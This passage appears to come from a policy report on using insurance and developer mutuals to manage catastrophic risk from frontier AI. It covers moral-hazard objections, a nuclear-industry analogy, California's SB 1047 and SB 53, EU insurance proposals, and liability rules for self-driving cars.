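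Insurance can also make companies less careful. Trout reports that it has sometimes increased routine pollution but seems to have reduced severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, probably because insurers watch companies more closely when one claim could be very large. Trout expects companies to take the least care under government schemes like the US oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one.

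The last objection is that private oversight could weaken the pressure for public regulation. A government that had made developers form a mutual might feel it had dealt with the problem and never hire its own experts. Trout accepts this danger but gives counterexamples, such as car insurers lobbying to make airbags compulsory.

The nuclear example mostly supports the critics. The nuclear industry's institute could threaten a badly run plant partly because the federal regulator could revoke the plant's licence. No US agency licenses frontier AI developers, so an AI mutual would have less to threaten its members with, unless the law barred uninsured developers from operating.

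### What legislatures have adopted

No legislature appears to have made frontier developers insure against catastrophes, or created a backstop for AI losses, by early December 2026.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on developers' liability, in 2024. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it caps financial penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Victims could still sue for much more under ordinary law.

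In 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Parliament wanted to cap compensation for death or injury at €2 million, a limit better suited to accidents caused by a faulty machine than to a catastrophe. The Commission never proposed the requirement, and in 2025 it withdrew a milder proposal on AI liability.

Legislatures have set insurance rules for self-driving cars. A 2018 British law makes the car's insurer compensate victims, then lets it recover the money from the manufacturer if the vehicle was at fault. California requires companies that test such cars to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Trout's narrow mandate would require at least 400 times as much.

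CSIS reports that China's government recently announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable for businesses. The measures are meant to speed up AI adoption.
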